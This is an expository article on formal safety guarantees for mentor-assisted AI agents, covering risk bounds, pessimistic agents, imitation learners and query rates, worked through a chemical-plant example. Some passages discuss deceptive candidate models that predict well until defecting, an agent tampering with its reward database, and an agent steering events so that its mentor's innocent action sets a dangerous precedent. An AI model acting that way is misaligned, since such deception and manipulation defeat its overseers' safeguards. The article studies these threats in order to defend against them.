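Excess risk = O( L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ) )

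For any fixed n, this goes to zero, so the regret is subconstant. A smaller ε would further reduce the loss from each mistake, but the agent would find more states unfamiliar and ask for help more often.

### How predictable the mentor must be

The theorem requires the mentor to follow a fixed, deterministic policy from a class the agent knows in advance. An operator who gets tired on night shifts meets this requirement only if the state includes the hour or something else that captures the tiredness. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions.

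Under the first condition, the class has finite VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the policies in the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules of the form "large dose below some temperature, small dose above it", because such rules can give either dose at one temperature, but none gives the small dose at 70 degrees and the large dose at 80.

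Smoothness limits how precisely an adversary can choose the next state. The probability of the next state falling in any given set must be at most 1/σ times that set's probability under some fixed baseline distribution. This condition is harder to meet in a real plant than it sounds, because temperatures change gradually. If the next reading always lies within half a degree of the last one, and the baseline is uniform over 100 degrees, 1/σ must be at least 100.

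Under the second condition, the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, and the adversary may choose any states. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even though some policy in the class is always right. For temperature thresholds it is infinite. The adversary starts at 50 degrees and declares the learner's guess wrong, which leaves half of the range for the true threshold. It then picks the middle of that half, and can repeat this forever. If the threshold can take only 1,024 values, the adversary can halve the range only ten times, so the dimension is 10.

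### What the plant gets

For T = 1,000,000, with L, d and the hidden constant set to 1 and the term 1/σ left out, the bounds on the excess risk are:

| n | Familiar distance ε (2025) | 2025 bound, power of T alone | 2025 bound, times ln T | 2024 bound, power of T alone | 2024 bound, times ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 44% | 1% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 138% | 6% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 18% | 246% | 14% | 192% |
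| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 437% | 28% | 393% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 737% | 52% | 716% |

A bound of 100% or more is vacuous because no probability can exceed 100%. With the factor ln T ≈ 14 included, the 2025 bound is below 100% only if a single number describes the state. If the state consists of temperature and pressure, the bound drops below 100% after about 24 million minutes, or 46 years. With ten readings, this takes about 10⁴⁴ minutes.

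The column of distances shows that, with ten readings and a horizon of a million, the agent treats a state as familiar if it lies within 0.28 units of a matching answer. If the other nine readings agree, the agent may apply an answer recorded at 60 degrees when the reading is 88. A mistake of that size can carry a 28% risk of explosion. The designers could require a smaller distance, but the agent would then need far more answers to cover a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a stock of recorded answers could help considerably. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Its regret bound also depends exponentially on n and is most meaningful in low dimensions.

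The 2024 paper has the better exponent, −1/(2n+1) instead of −1/(2n+2). For n = 1, its agent treats a state as familiar only within 0.0001 units, a tenth of the distance in the 2025 paper, so it asks for help more often. The 2025 proof gives a slower rate but works with any default learner that makes few mistakes, while the 2024 proof covers only one algorithm. The 2024 figures may also be too low. In the version that measures the plain difference in survival, the proof for VC classes has an extra factor of ln(1/ε) that the theorem omits. For n = 1, this factor is about 9 and raises the bound from 14% to 127%.

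The proof of the 2025 bound gives its hidden constant. For n = d = σ = L = 1, the learner needs up to 41 million candidate policies and makes at most about 880 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the bound, so the total is 88%, twice the figure in the table. The bound falls to 1% at a horizon of 2.7 billion years. If there are five doses instead of two, the agent runs one copy of the learner for each dose. This multiplies the bound by five and makes it vacuous at a million minutes. The slow drift in temperature also makes the bound vacuous under the theorem as stated, because a 1/σ of 100 raises the factor of 14 to 114.

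The bound is tighter for classes with finite Littlestone dimension d. A suitable learner that sees every answer makes at most d mistakes, with no logarithmic factor, so the excess risk is at most L · d · T^(−1/(2n+2)), with no hidden constant. For d = 1, this gives exactly the "power of T alone" figures for 2025. The smallest class with d = 1 has two policies, so the agent only has to find out which of two known rules the operator follows. With 1,024 possible thresholds, d is 10 and the bound for n = 1 is 32%.

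### A much better bound for a single thermometer

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a different algorithm for one-dimensional states, with a guarantee strong enough to be useful. The guarantee assumes that the range of states splits into at most K intervals and that the mentor takes the same action throughout each one. For an operator with a single threshold, K is 2. An adversary may choose the states, and the agent doesn't need to know K or L.

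The agent divides the temperature range into small buckets, say 20,000 of them, each 0.005 degrees wide. The first time the temperature falls in a bucket, the agent asks the mentor, and it reuses the answer whenever the temperature returns there. After 50 uses, it splits the bucket in half, and it needs a new answer for any half that doesn't contain one.

If the operator gives the same dose throughout a bucket, reusing the answer is never a mistake. Mistakes can happen only in the bucket that contains the 80-degree threshold, and the agent uses that bucket at most 50 times before halving it. With L = 1, those 50 uses add at most 50/20,000 = 0.0025 to the total risk. The next 50 uses add at most half as much, because the bucket is half as wide, and so on, so the total is at most 0.005. The theorem gives a slightly looser bound on the excess risk, 2LKT/g², where g is the number of buckets per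 unit of distance. For the plant, this bound is 1%, with at most 100,000 queries in a million minutes.

With one thermometer, a simple operator and L = 1, the agent can run for two years, ask the operator for help in at most one minute in ten on average, and add at most one percentage point to the chance of losing the plant. This bound has no hidden constants. The method depends on a one-dimensional state, because the operator's rule then changes at a single point, and only one bucket of each size can contain that point. If the state has ten readings, the rule changes along a surface that passes through a great many buckets.

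### The mentor's own risk

All of these bounds limit only the risk that the agent adds. If the operator's doses carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each minute, the plant has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million minutes. If the agent adds at most 1 percentage point to the total risk, that chance is still at least 36%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

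The comparison is also made in the states the agent itself reaches. Suppose the agent lets the temperature rise to 95 degrees, where even the operator's best dose leaves a 10% chance of an explosion. The operator would never have let it get that far. But once the agent is there and copies the operator's dose, the 10% counts as the operator's risk, and the excess risk is zero.

This gap closes because the bound holds for every admissible payoff function at once, meaning every one that satisfies local generalization with the constant L. The agent never observes payoffs, so its doses, and the states that follow, would be the same under any payoff function. Someone could let the agent run for two years, choose the payoff function afterwards, and still apply the theorem.

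The analyst can therefore let μₜ be the probability that the next reading stays below 90 degrees. If the operator's doses generalize locally here too, the bound limits the total extra probability, over the run, that the agent's doses push the temperature past 90. The bound then covers the creep as well as the explosion. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use payoff functions of this kind to derive a guarantee about reward from one about avoiding catastrophe.

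The same run also satisfies a bound for explosions, another for toxic leaks and another for injuries. If each bound is 1%, the chance that the agent causes an extra disaster of any of these kinds could be as high as 3%. To get a 1% bound for all three together, the analyst has to define the catastrophe as "any of the three" and check local generalization for that definition. A harm whose risk changes ten times as fast between neighbouring states has an L of 10 and a bound ten times as large.

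Untreated waste is an easier case. A regret-minimizing agent may learn to release it because doing so earns more reward, but this agent has no reward. If the operator always treats the waste, no stored answer ever matches a proposal to release it, so the familiarity test makes the agent ask whenever it proposes a release, and the operator treats the waste instead.

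## Bounding events that nobody has specified

To use the catastrophe bounds of Plaut and colleagues, someone has to name a harm and check that its risk generalizes locally. But a plant can also fail in ways its designers haven't thought of. Cohen and Hutter want a guarantee that covers those failures. Their agent pursues reward, but it judges every plan by the worst result it still considers plausible. If nobody has ever tried an action, its worst plausible result is usually very bad.

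### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent's world-models form a countable list, which must include the true environment. Each has a prior weight and predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history so far, so the theory works even if the plant never returns to the same state. At each step:

1. The agent updates the models' probabilities and takes models from the top of the ranking until their total probability exceeds β, a number just below 1 that the designers choose.
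2. For each policy, it calculates the expected discounted reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure, the pessimistic value.
3. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It either follows this policy or asks the mentor.

Suppose three world-models remain for the plant, and the agent is comparing the usual dose with a new one. The table gives normalized values.

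| World-model | Probability | Value of the usual dose | Value of the new dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0 |

An agent that maximized its average reward would give the new dose, which is worth 0.869 on average. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only model A and also gives the new dose. With β = 0.95, it considers models A and B. The new dose has a pessimistic value of 0.20, so the agent prefers the usual one. With β = 0.98, it considers model C too, and the pessimistic value of the new dose is 0.

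An agent this cautious explores very little, so it needs the mentor to show it what else works. To decide whether to ask, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, then calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. The agent asks if this amount exceeds the best pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.85, the best pessimistic value is 0.80, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 2.5%.

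The agent also asks for help whenever the best pessimistic value is 0, because every plan then gets zero reward in some plausible world. To keep this from happening forever, Cohen and Hutter require every true reward to be at least some small positive number. The plant's designers could meet this condition by assigning a reward of 0.01 to a bad minute instead of 0.

### A world where the event ends all reward

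An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. (E no longer stands for the expected value.) E happens when the history up to and including the latest action is in the set. For example, E could be "a dose above 40 litres while the pressure is rising".

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

that the agent never, in its whole life, makes E happen for the first time. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. If E happens at all, the mentor chose the action that first caused it. The proof has five steps:

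1. Define a world-model μ_E that is identical to the true environment until E happens. From then on, every reward in μ_E is 0.
2. Check that μ_E is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter put every world-model on the list that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E runs the program for μ and also checks at each step whether E has happened. If this check is cheap enough, the combined program stays within the limits, so μ_E has a positive prior weight. The constant c_E is the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ).
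3. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make exactly the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The probability of μ_E therefore stays at c_E times the probability of μ.
4. Suppose the probability of μ_E is above 1 − β. All the other models together then have less than β, so the agent can't reach its quota without μ_E. Any plan that starts by causing E has a pessimistic value of 0. If another plan has a positive value, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the agent asks. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E itself.
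5. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the probability of the truth, μ, at some point falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. Doob's inequality limits the chance of this.

An example shows how Doob's inequality works here. Suppose half of all feed batches are acidic, so the true model assigns an acidic batch probability 1/2, while a rival model assigns it 3/4. Each model starts with probability 1/2, so the inverse of the true model's probability starts at 2. An acidic batch raises this inverse to 2.5, and any other batch lowers it to 1.5. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is still 2. In general, the inverse doesn't rise on average as long as the data come from the true environment.

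By Doob's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. If the chance were higher, a gambler could profit from a fair game by buying at the start and selling at c times the price. So the truth's probability has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c. Setting c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

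The product c_E · w(μ) is w(μ_E), the prior weight of the world where E ends all reward. Suppose the true world μ has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, c_E is 10⁻³, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, so the agent has to plan for the worst case among worlds that together hold all but that fraction of its probability.

These weights are generous. Designers commonly halve a model's prior weight for each additional bit in its program. Under that rule, a weight of 10⁻⁶ allows about 20 bits to describe the entire plant, and a c_E of 10⁻³ allows about 10 bits to describe the event. If describing the plant takes 1,000 bits (125 typed characters), 1 − β has to be below about 10⁻³⁰⁶.

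Cohen and Hutter argue that w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor can run the plant first while the agent only watches. The agent's probabilities at the end of this period become its new prior. If w(μ) rises to one half, the designers can set 1 − β to 5 × 10⁻⁶. But watching does not change c_E, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens, so a complicated event remains hard to cover however long the mentor demonstrates.

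In a post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen gives a more dramatic example of an event: "Everyone is probably about to be dead." According to the post, the designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, not a formal definition of it. That limit is enough to put μ_E on the list, but the designers also need to know roughly how small c_E is before they can choose β. If a program needs 10,000 bits to recognize the event, c_E is around 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Cohen does mention that more complex events need a higher β.

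Once the designers have chosen β, it covers many events without adding to the chance that the proof fails. The proof fails only if the truth's probability falls below a threshold, and this threshold is lower for events with a larger c_E. In the worked case, a single 1% chance of failure covers every event with a c_E of at least 10⁻³ at once. By contrast, the separate bounds of Plaut and colleagues have to be added together to cover several events.

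However, no value of β below 1 covers every event. The prior weights add up to 1, so at most a billion models can have a weight of 10⁻⁹ or more. In choosing β, the designers in effect choose how complicated an unforeseen harm can be before the guarantee no longer applies.

### What counts as a precedent

The definition of an event can undermine the guarantee. Suppose the designers have in mind the event E, "the plant has exploded". The agent gives a fatal dose, and the next observation shows the explosion. Any action would now make E happen, because the history already contains an explosion. The agent asks the operator, whose action makes E happen, so the theorem holds even though the agent's dose caused the explosion. The agent had a reason to avoid the dose, because μ_E predicts zero reward after the explosion, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this reason is strong enough.

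For the theorem to cover the fatal dose itself, E has to be something like "a dose with at least a 1% chance of leading to an explosion". This event happens at the moment of the dose, so the theorem applies to it in principle. But recognizing it requires forecasting the plant's future, and according to the post, the event may be too hard to compute to belong to the class the theorem covers.

The mentor can also end the protection against an event by causing it once. Suppose the operator vents gas into the air during an emergency. The next reward is positive, which was impossible under μ_E, so the agent rules out μ_E. It may then vent gas every minute without violating the theorem. "Venting without an emergency" is still unprecedented, but it is a separate event with its own, probably smaller, constant. The designers can't use the event "the agent vents without being told to", because the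 histories in the theorem contain actions, observations and rewards but don't record who chose each action.

The agent may also avoid harmless actions because nobody has tried them. If nobody has ever given a dose of 12.5 litres, some world-model predicts that this dose would end all reward. As long as the agent considers that model, it won't give the dose on its own, even if doing so would slightly improve the product. This can be dangerous in an emergency if the only remedy is to open a valve that nobody has ever opened. One reader of the post remarked that even extreme circumstances cannot move such a conservative agent to extreme action. Cohen admits to not knowing how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe.

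Cohen and Hutter derive two corollaries. The first, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", takes E to be any action that the mentor would never take in the given situation. By definition, the mentor can't set a precedent for such an action, so the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to 0 as β approaches 1. "Never" means with probability exactly zero, so if an operator has even a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the fatal dose, E doesn't include it. The program for μ_E also has to compute what the operator would never do, which could make c_E extremely small.

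The second corollary is that causing E is useless to the agent as a means to something else. Suppose nobody has ever switched off the temperature alarm. The agent might make more product with the alarm off, but a plan that switches it off has a pessimistic value of 0 at the moment it does so. The corollary holds with the same probability as the theorem.

Pessimism may also discourage the agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the laboratory tests each batch and enters the reward in a database. One world-model predicts reward from the quality of the product, and another predicts it from whatever number is in the database. Both fit all past data. An ordinary Bayesian agent might alter the database to find out which model is right. If the pessimistic agent takes both models into account, it values altering the database at no more than the first model predicts, which is presumably little.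 Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument. Cohen expects the argument to require much less pessimism than the theorem does.

### The coin-flip mentor

Even a very pessimistic agent need not become a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent can choose heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor flips a fair coin at each step and so earns 3/4 on average. For any β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1.

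The proof uses the result that the agent's policy comes to be worth at least as much as the mentor's. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has just picked tails. If it alternated from there, its rewards would be 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1 and so on, with a normalized value of 0.737. This is less than 3/4, and it is the most the agent could earn if heads never got ahead of tails. So after every tails, heads must get ahead within a limited number of steps, which pushes the long-run share of heads above one half.

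An observer who sees only the actions can detect this by comparing two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is slightly biased towards heads. The probability that the observer ever becomes 99% certain of the bias is small if the mentor acts throughout, but it is 1 with the agent.

The precedent theorem also applies to this event, since the observer's calculation is simple. If β is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't choose the heads that convinces the observer. But the event still happens with probability 1, so that heads almost certainly comes from the mentor. The agent brings the count to the point where one more heads would convince the observer, and then an innocent flip by the mentor sets the precedent. In the plant, the theorem wouldn't rule out an agent that lets the reactor heat up until any dose the operator could give would take it past the limit.

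### An agent that only copies

The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues closes this gap, but at the cost of giving up reward altogether. Its only aim is to act as the mentor would. Instead of world-models, it has a list of candidate policies for the mentor, each with a prior weight, and the mentor's true policy must be on the list. The agent updates the weights whenever it sees the mentor act. At each step:

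1. The agent ranks the candidates by their current probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
2. For each action, it looks up the probability under every candidate it has kept, and takes the action itself with the lowest of these probabilities.
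3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the agent asks the mentor.

Suppose the agent has kept two candidates for the plant's operator, and the first is correct:

| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Agent takes it alone | Total, including the operator's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Medium dose | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
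| Large dose | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The agent asks with probability 0.2, and the operator then gives the large dose one time in ten, so the probability of a large dose is 0.02. The agent never gives the large dose on its own, because one plausible candidate would never give it. Cohen et al. (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, later summarized this kind of caution as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

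As long as the agent keeps the true candidate, the lowest probability can't exceed the true probability. Asking adds at most θ times the true probability, so the agent's probability for any action is at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's. The medium dose in the table reaches this limit, since 0.36 = 1.2 × 0.3. Over many steps these factors multiply, but each factor approaches 1 as the candidates' probabilities converge and queries become rare.

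This comparison covers whole sequences of events only if the plant and the operator respond to what happened, regardless of who did it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. An operator who stops watching the gauges whenever the agent is in control violates it.

### The bound on unlikely events

Take any bad event that the first t actions and observations determine, and let p be its probability with the mentor acting throughout. Let q be the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge and the imitator has always kept the true candidate. Then

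q ≤ t²s / ( ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) )³, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

|A| is the number of actions, and w is the prior weight of the true candidate. The agent ever drops the true candidate with a probability of at most α/w. The total probability of the event is therefore at most q + α/w.

If p goes to 0 while t stays fixed, the bound on q also goes to 0, but extremely slowly. With five doses, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001 (so α/w is 1%), the theorem guarantees that q stays below 1% over a million minutes only if the operator's own risk p is below about 10^(−218,000,000), which no operator could achieve.

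For a run of this length, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so q is at most 2^t · p. This requires p to be below about 10^(−301,032), which is still absurdly small but far larger than the value the theorem requires. With these settings, the theorem gives the tighter bound only after about 720 million years.

The bound is this weak because the limit on queries applies only on average. If the query probabilities in a run add up to 3, the factors multiply to at most e³, or about 20, and a one-in-a-million event becomes at most a one-in-50,000 event. But the runs in which an unlikely event happens could also be runs in which the agent asks unusually often. The proof has to allow for this, and the less likely the event, the more queries those runs could contain.

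The bound gives a usable number if the operator would never give the fatal dose. In that case p and q are both 0, and the agent's lifetime chance of giving that dose is at most α/w, or 1% with these settings. The first corollary of the precedent theorem is similar, but it also requires designers to know c_E, which depends on how complicated the event is. For the imitator, they only have to estimate w. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating w, and they count this among the main weaknesses of the result.

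The two agents also treat precedents differently. After the operator vents gas once in an emergency, the pessimistic agent may vent gas at any time. The imitator treats a single venting only as evidence about when this operator vents gas. It can also give a new dose that the operator would probably have given. The comparison is with a run in which the mentor is in charge from the beginning, so it counts a slow rise in temperature that the operator would have prevented.

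A simulation by Cohen and colleagues resembles the coin-flip example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing at random in proportions that suit each client. A client quits if some other set of proportions ever explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set. The imitator started with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. The pessimistic agent offers no such protection, since it is certain to fail the coin-flip observer's test eventually.

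But there is no reason to expect an imitator to improve on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter do expect the pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This argument is also informal, and the coin-flip example is their only formal case of an agent that surpasses its mentor.

### Candidates that predict well until it matters

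*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation result, applies it to the fear that a learning algorithm might select a model with aims of its own. Such a model could predict correctly until a false prediction would serve those aims. Suppose one candidate predicts the operator perfectly for 900,000 minutes and then assigns a probability of 1 to the fatal dose. If the agent has also kept the true candidate, which assigns this dose a probability of 0, the minimum is 0, so the agent asks the operator instead.

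Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. One of the six is that a model could deceive the people training it.

In the comments on the post, Kosoy sketched a simpler rule for two actions and candidates that never act at random. The designers assume that malign candidates have a total prior weight of at most, say, 2%. The agent adds up the weight of the remaining candidates that support each action. It acts alone only if one action leads by more than 2 percentage points or if no remaining candidate supports the other. If the large dose has 35% and the small dose 30%, the agent gives the large dose, because it would lead even without the malign candidates. At 31% against 30%, the agent asks. A reply warned that the argument might not hold for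 candidates that act at random, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

Another commenter pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless candidate. For example, one candidate might close an outlet before reducing the feed, while another opens the feed after clearing the outlet. An agent that closed the outlet and then opened the feed would build up dangerous pressure, even though either candidate's full sequence would have been safe. The imitator's bound already accounts for this, because it compares whole sequences with what the true mentor would have done.

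Cohen also asked whether Kosoy's regret theorem could limit the ratio between the agent's and the mentor's chances of an unsafe action, without the designers knowing the mentor's chance in advance. Kosoy had worked out the details only for a mentor who never takes unsafe actions. Kosoy replied that the result extends to a mentor who occasionally does, provided that the mentor is much less likely to take an unsafe action than an optimal one. But the designers have to know both probabilities to get the best regret bound. If they don't, they can choose settings that vary with the horizon so that regret still goes to zero in the limit, but they then have no figure for regret at any particular horizon.

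Cohen answered that α depends only on a guess about the prior weight of the true mentor policy, not on guesses about a possibly endless list of traps. Kosoy argued that Kosoy's own agent needs stronger assumptions because it has to come close to the best possible policy, while the imitator only has to reproduce what the mentor does.

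## How often the agent must ask

An agent that asked the operator every minute would be exactly as safe as the operator, but it would save nobody any work. The theorems therefore also limit how often the agent asks. They do so in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- Vanishing query probability: the chance that the agent asks at step t goes to 0 as t grows.
- Sublinear count: the expected number of queries in T steps grows more slowly than T.
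- Finite expected total: the average number of queries over the agent's whole life, however long, is finite.
- Tail bound: the agent asks more than K times with at most a stated probability.

Suppose the agent asks at minute t with probability 1/t, independently of all other minutes, so the query probability approaches zero. The expected number of queries in the first T minutes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or roughly ln T + 0.58, which comes to 14 queries in a million minutes and 21 in a billion. Few operators would object to this sublinear growth, but the sum grows without limit, so the expected total is infinite. The agent is also certain to ask infinitely often, so no fixed number K can serve as a lifetime limit. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected total is about 1.64 queries.

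A sublinear query count doesn't imply that the query probability approaches zero. An agent that asks at minutes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on asks only 1,000 times in a million minutes, but its query probability returns to 1 at every square-numbered minute. A finite expected total is the strongest of the four guarantees because it implies the others. For example, it gives a tail bound, since the chance that the total exceeds ten times its expected value is at most 10%. A tail bound alone can be weak. If an agent asks 100 times in 99% of runs and every minute in the rest, it has only a 1% chance of asking more than 100 times, but its expected count still grows linearly.

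### Three Bayesian agents

For the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter prove only that the query probability goes to zero, and they give no rate. Queries become rare as the agent's policy comes to perform as well as the mentor's. The expected number of queries is sublinear in any one environment, but the result doesn't bound how much longer queries take to become rare in one environment than in another. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a single sublinear function of T to bound the number of queries for every mentor and every payoff function.

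The agent always asks when its best plan has a pessimistic value of 0. In all other situations it asks at most half the time, if the random amount in its query rule is uniform between 0 and 2. A more pessimistic agent considers more worlds in which a plan might earn nothing, so a very cautious agent could start by asking constantly for a long time. Cohen and Hutter prove only that the pessimistic value eventually stops being 0.

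For the imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the cubes of the query probabilities:

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

E is again the expected value, θₜ is the probability of a query at step t, and the sum runs over the agent's whole life. Because the sum of cubes is finite, the query probability must approach zero, but the expected number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if θₜ is 1/t, the cubes add up to about 1.2, while the probabilities add up to infinity.

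The bound does limit the expected number of queries over a fixed number of steps, T. If s is the bound's right-hand side, Hölder's inequality gives a limit of T^(2/3) · s^(1/3). With five doses, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is 1.26 trillion and its cube root is about 10,800. For a million minutes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the limit is 108 million queries. It drops below one query per minute only after 2.4 million years. The limit is higher still for a safer agent, because cutting the lifetime chance of dropping the true candidate from 1% to 0.1% requires an α ten times smaller, which multiplies the limit by ten.

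The imitator asked far less in the travel-agent simulation, about 487 times in 32,768 steps. This rate slightly understates how often it asked when it had a recommendation to make, because in five out of eight steps no client wanted a restaurant. It referred about one in 25 of the 12,300 or so recommendations to the mentor. For the same simulation, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although 32,768 cubed probabilities cannot add up to more than 32,768. Cohen and colleagues describe their proof as circuitous and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

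Kosoy proves a tail bound on the number of queries over the agent's whole life:

The probability that the agent queries the mentor more than K times is at most C · ( Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + M/K ), where M = ( N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ) )^(1/4).

Here Ξ is the same factor as in the regret bound. With two hypotheses, ε = 0.1, five doses, a horizon of a million minutes and C = 1, the bound is about 0.29 + 518/K, so the chance of more than 10,000 queries is at most 34%. Raising K to a billion still leaves 29%, because the first term, which comes from the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, doesn't depend on K. The proof relies on the agent learning something about the truth from each query, so an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis might go on asking forever. With ten hypotheses, the first term alone is 4.3, so the bound is vacuous.

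M grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long allows ten times as many queries. The growth comes from the discard threshold η, which the designers have to lower for longer horizons to keep regret small. With a lower threshold, the agent retains more unlikely hypotheses and so has more to ask about. For a fixed η, the bound on queries doesn't depend on the horizon.

### More gauges, more questions

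For the agent with the familiarity test, Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the expected number of queries is

O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[diamⁿ]) ),

where diam is the greatest distance between any two states that occur in the run. (For classes with finite Littlestone dimension, the 1/σ term drops out.) The proof counts queries from three sources:

1. Random checks to train the learner. There are k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) of these on average.
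2. Wrong proposals in unfamiliar states. There are at most as many of these as the learner makes wrong proposals.
3. Correct proposals in unfamiliar states. Any two of these with the same action lie more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later state familiar. Only a limited number of such points fit into the state space.

With one thermometer, ε is 0.001 units, and the constants in the proof allow at most 3,000 queries from the third source. The random checks add 31,623 and the wrong proposals about 880, for a total of 35,500, or 51 a day. But the number of points that fit grows as 1/εⁿ, and further gauges quickly make the bound useless. The table gives the limits for a million minutes. The last column includes all the constants from the 2025 proof, for two doses, d = σ = 1, and readings that each vary over one unit:

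| Readings, n | 2024 paper, power of T alone | 2025 paper, power of T alone | 2025 paper, all factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 31,623 | 35,500 |
| 2 | 251,189 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 3 | 372,759 | 177,828 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 719,686 | 533,670 | 65 trillion |

With three or more readings, the full bound exceeds the number of minutes. Most of the 65 trillion comes from geometry. Two sets of ten readings can be up to √10 units apart, and the bound includes the tenth power of that distance, which is 100,000. It also includes a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, for packing points into a ball. A real plant would probably need far fewer queries, because temperature and pressure tend to move together and most combinations of readings never occur.

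The bounds are discouraging even when only their powers of T are considered. The bound on queries, as a share of all steps, shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), the same rate as the 2025 bound on excess risk. At a million minutes, this factor is 3% with one reading (n = 1) and 53% with ten (n = 10). Halving it takes a horizon 16 times as long with one reading and 4.2 million times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues call their query bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

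The four agents compare as follows. The figure for the posterior-sampling agent, Kosoy's, assumes two hypotheses and C = 1, and the familiarity-test agent has one thermometer:

| Agent | What the theorem limits | Growth with the horizon | Plant, horizon of a million minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Query probability, in the limit | No rate | No limit |
| Imitator | Sum of cubed query probabilities | T^(2/3) | Vacuous |
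| Posterior-sampling agent | Chance of more than K queries | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | More than 10,000 with probability at most 34% |
| Familiarity-test agent (2025) | Expected count | T^(3/4) | 35,500 |

### When a few questions are not enough

So few queries aren't always enough. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to 1 as T grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe, local generalization applies, the temperatures are uniformly random, and the agent knows L and every future temperature in advance.

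The proof constructs a plant that is as hard to learn as local generalization allows:

1. Divide the temperature range into f equal sections, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the large or the small dose is safe there.
2. Give the safe dose a payoff of 1 throughout its section. Give the wrong dose a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, falling in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.
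3. Let the operator know the result of every toss and always give the safe dose.

Local generalization holds because the payoffs never change faster than L per unit of distance. But both doses are equally safe at every boundary between sections, so the safe dose can switch there without breaking this limit, and the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to infer the safe dose in the next. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

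If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask once in each section and need no more help. If there were as many sections as time steps, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with probability of about e^(−L/2) or more, which is 61% for L = 1. The proof therefore sets the number of sections, f, to roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of queries.

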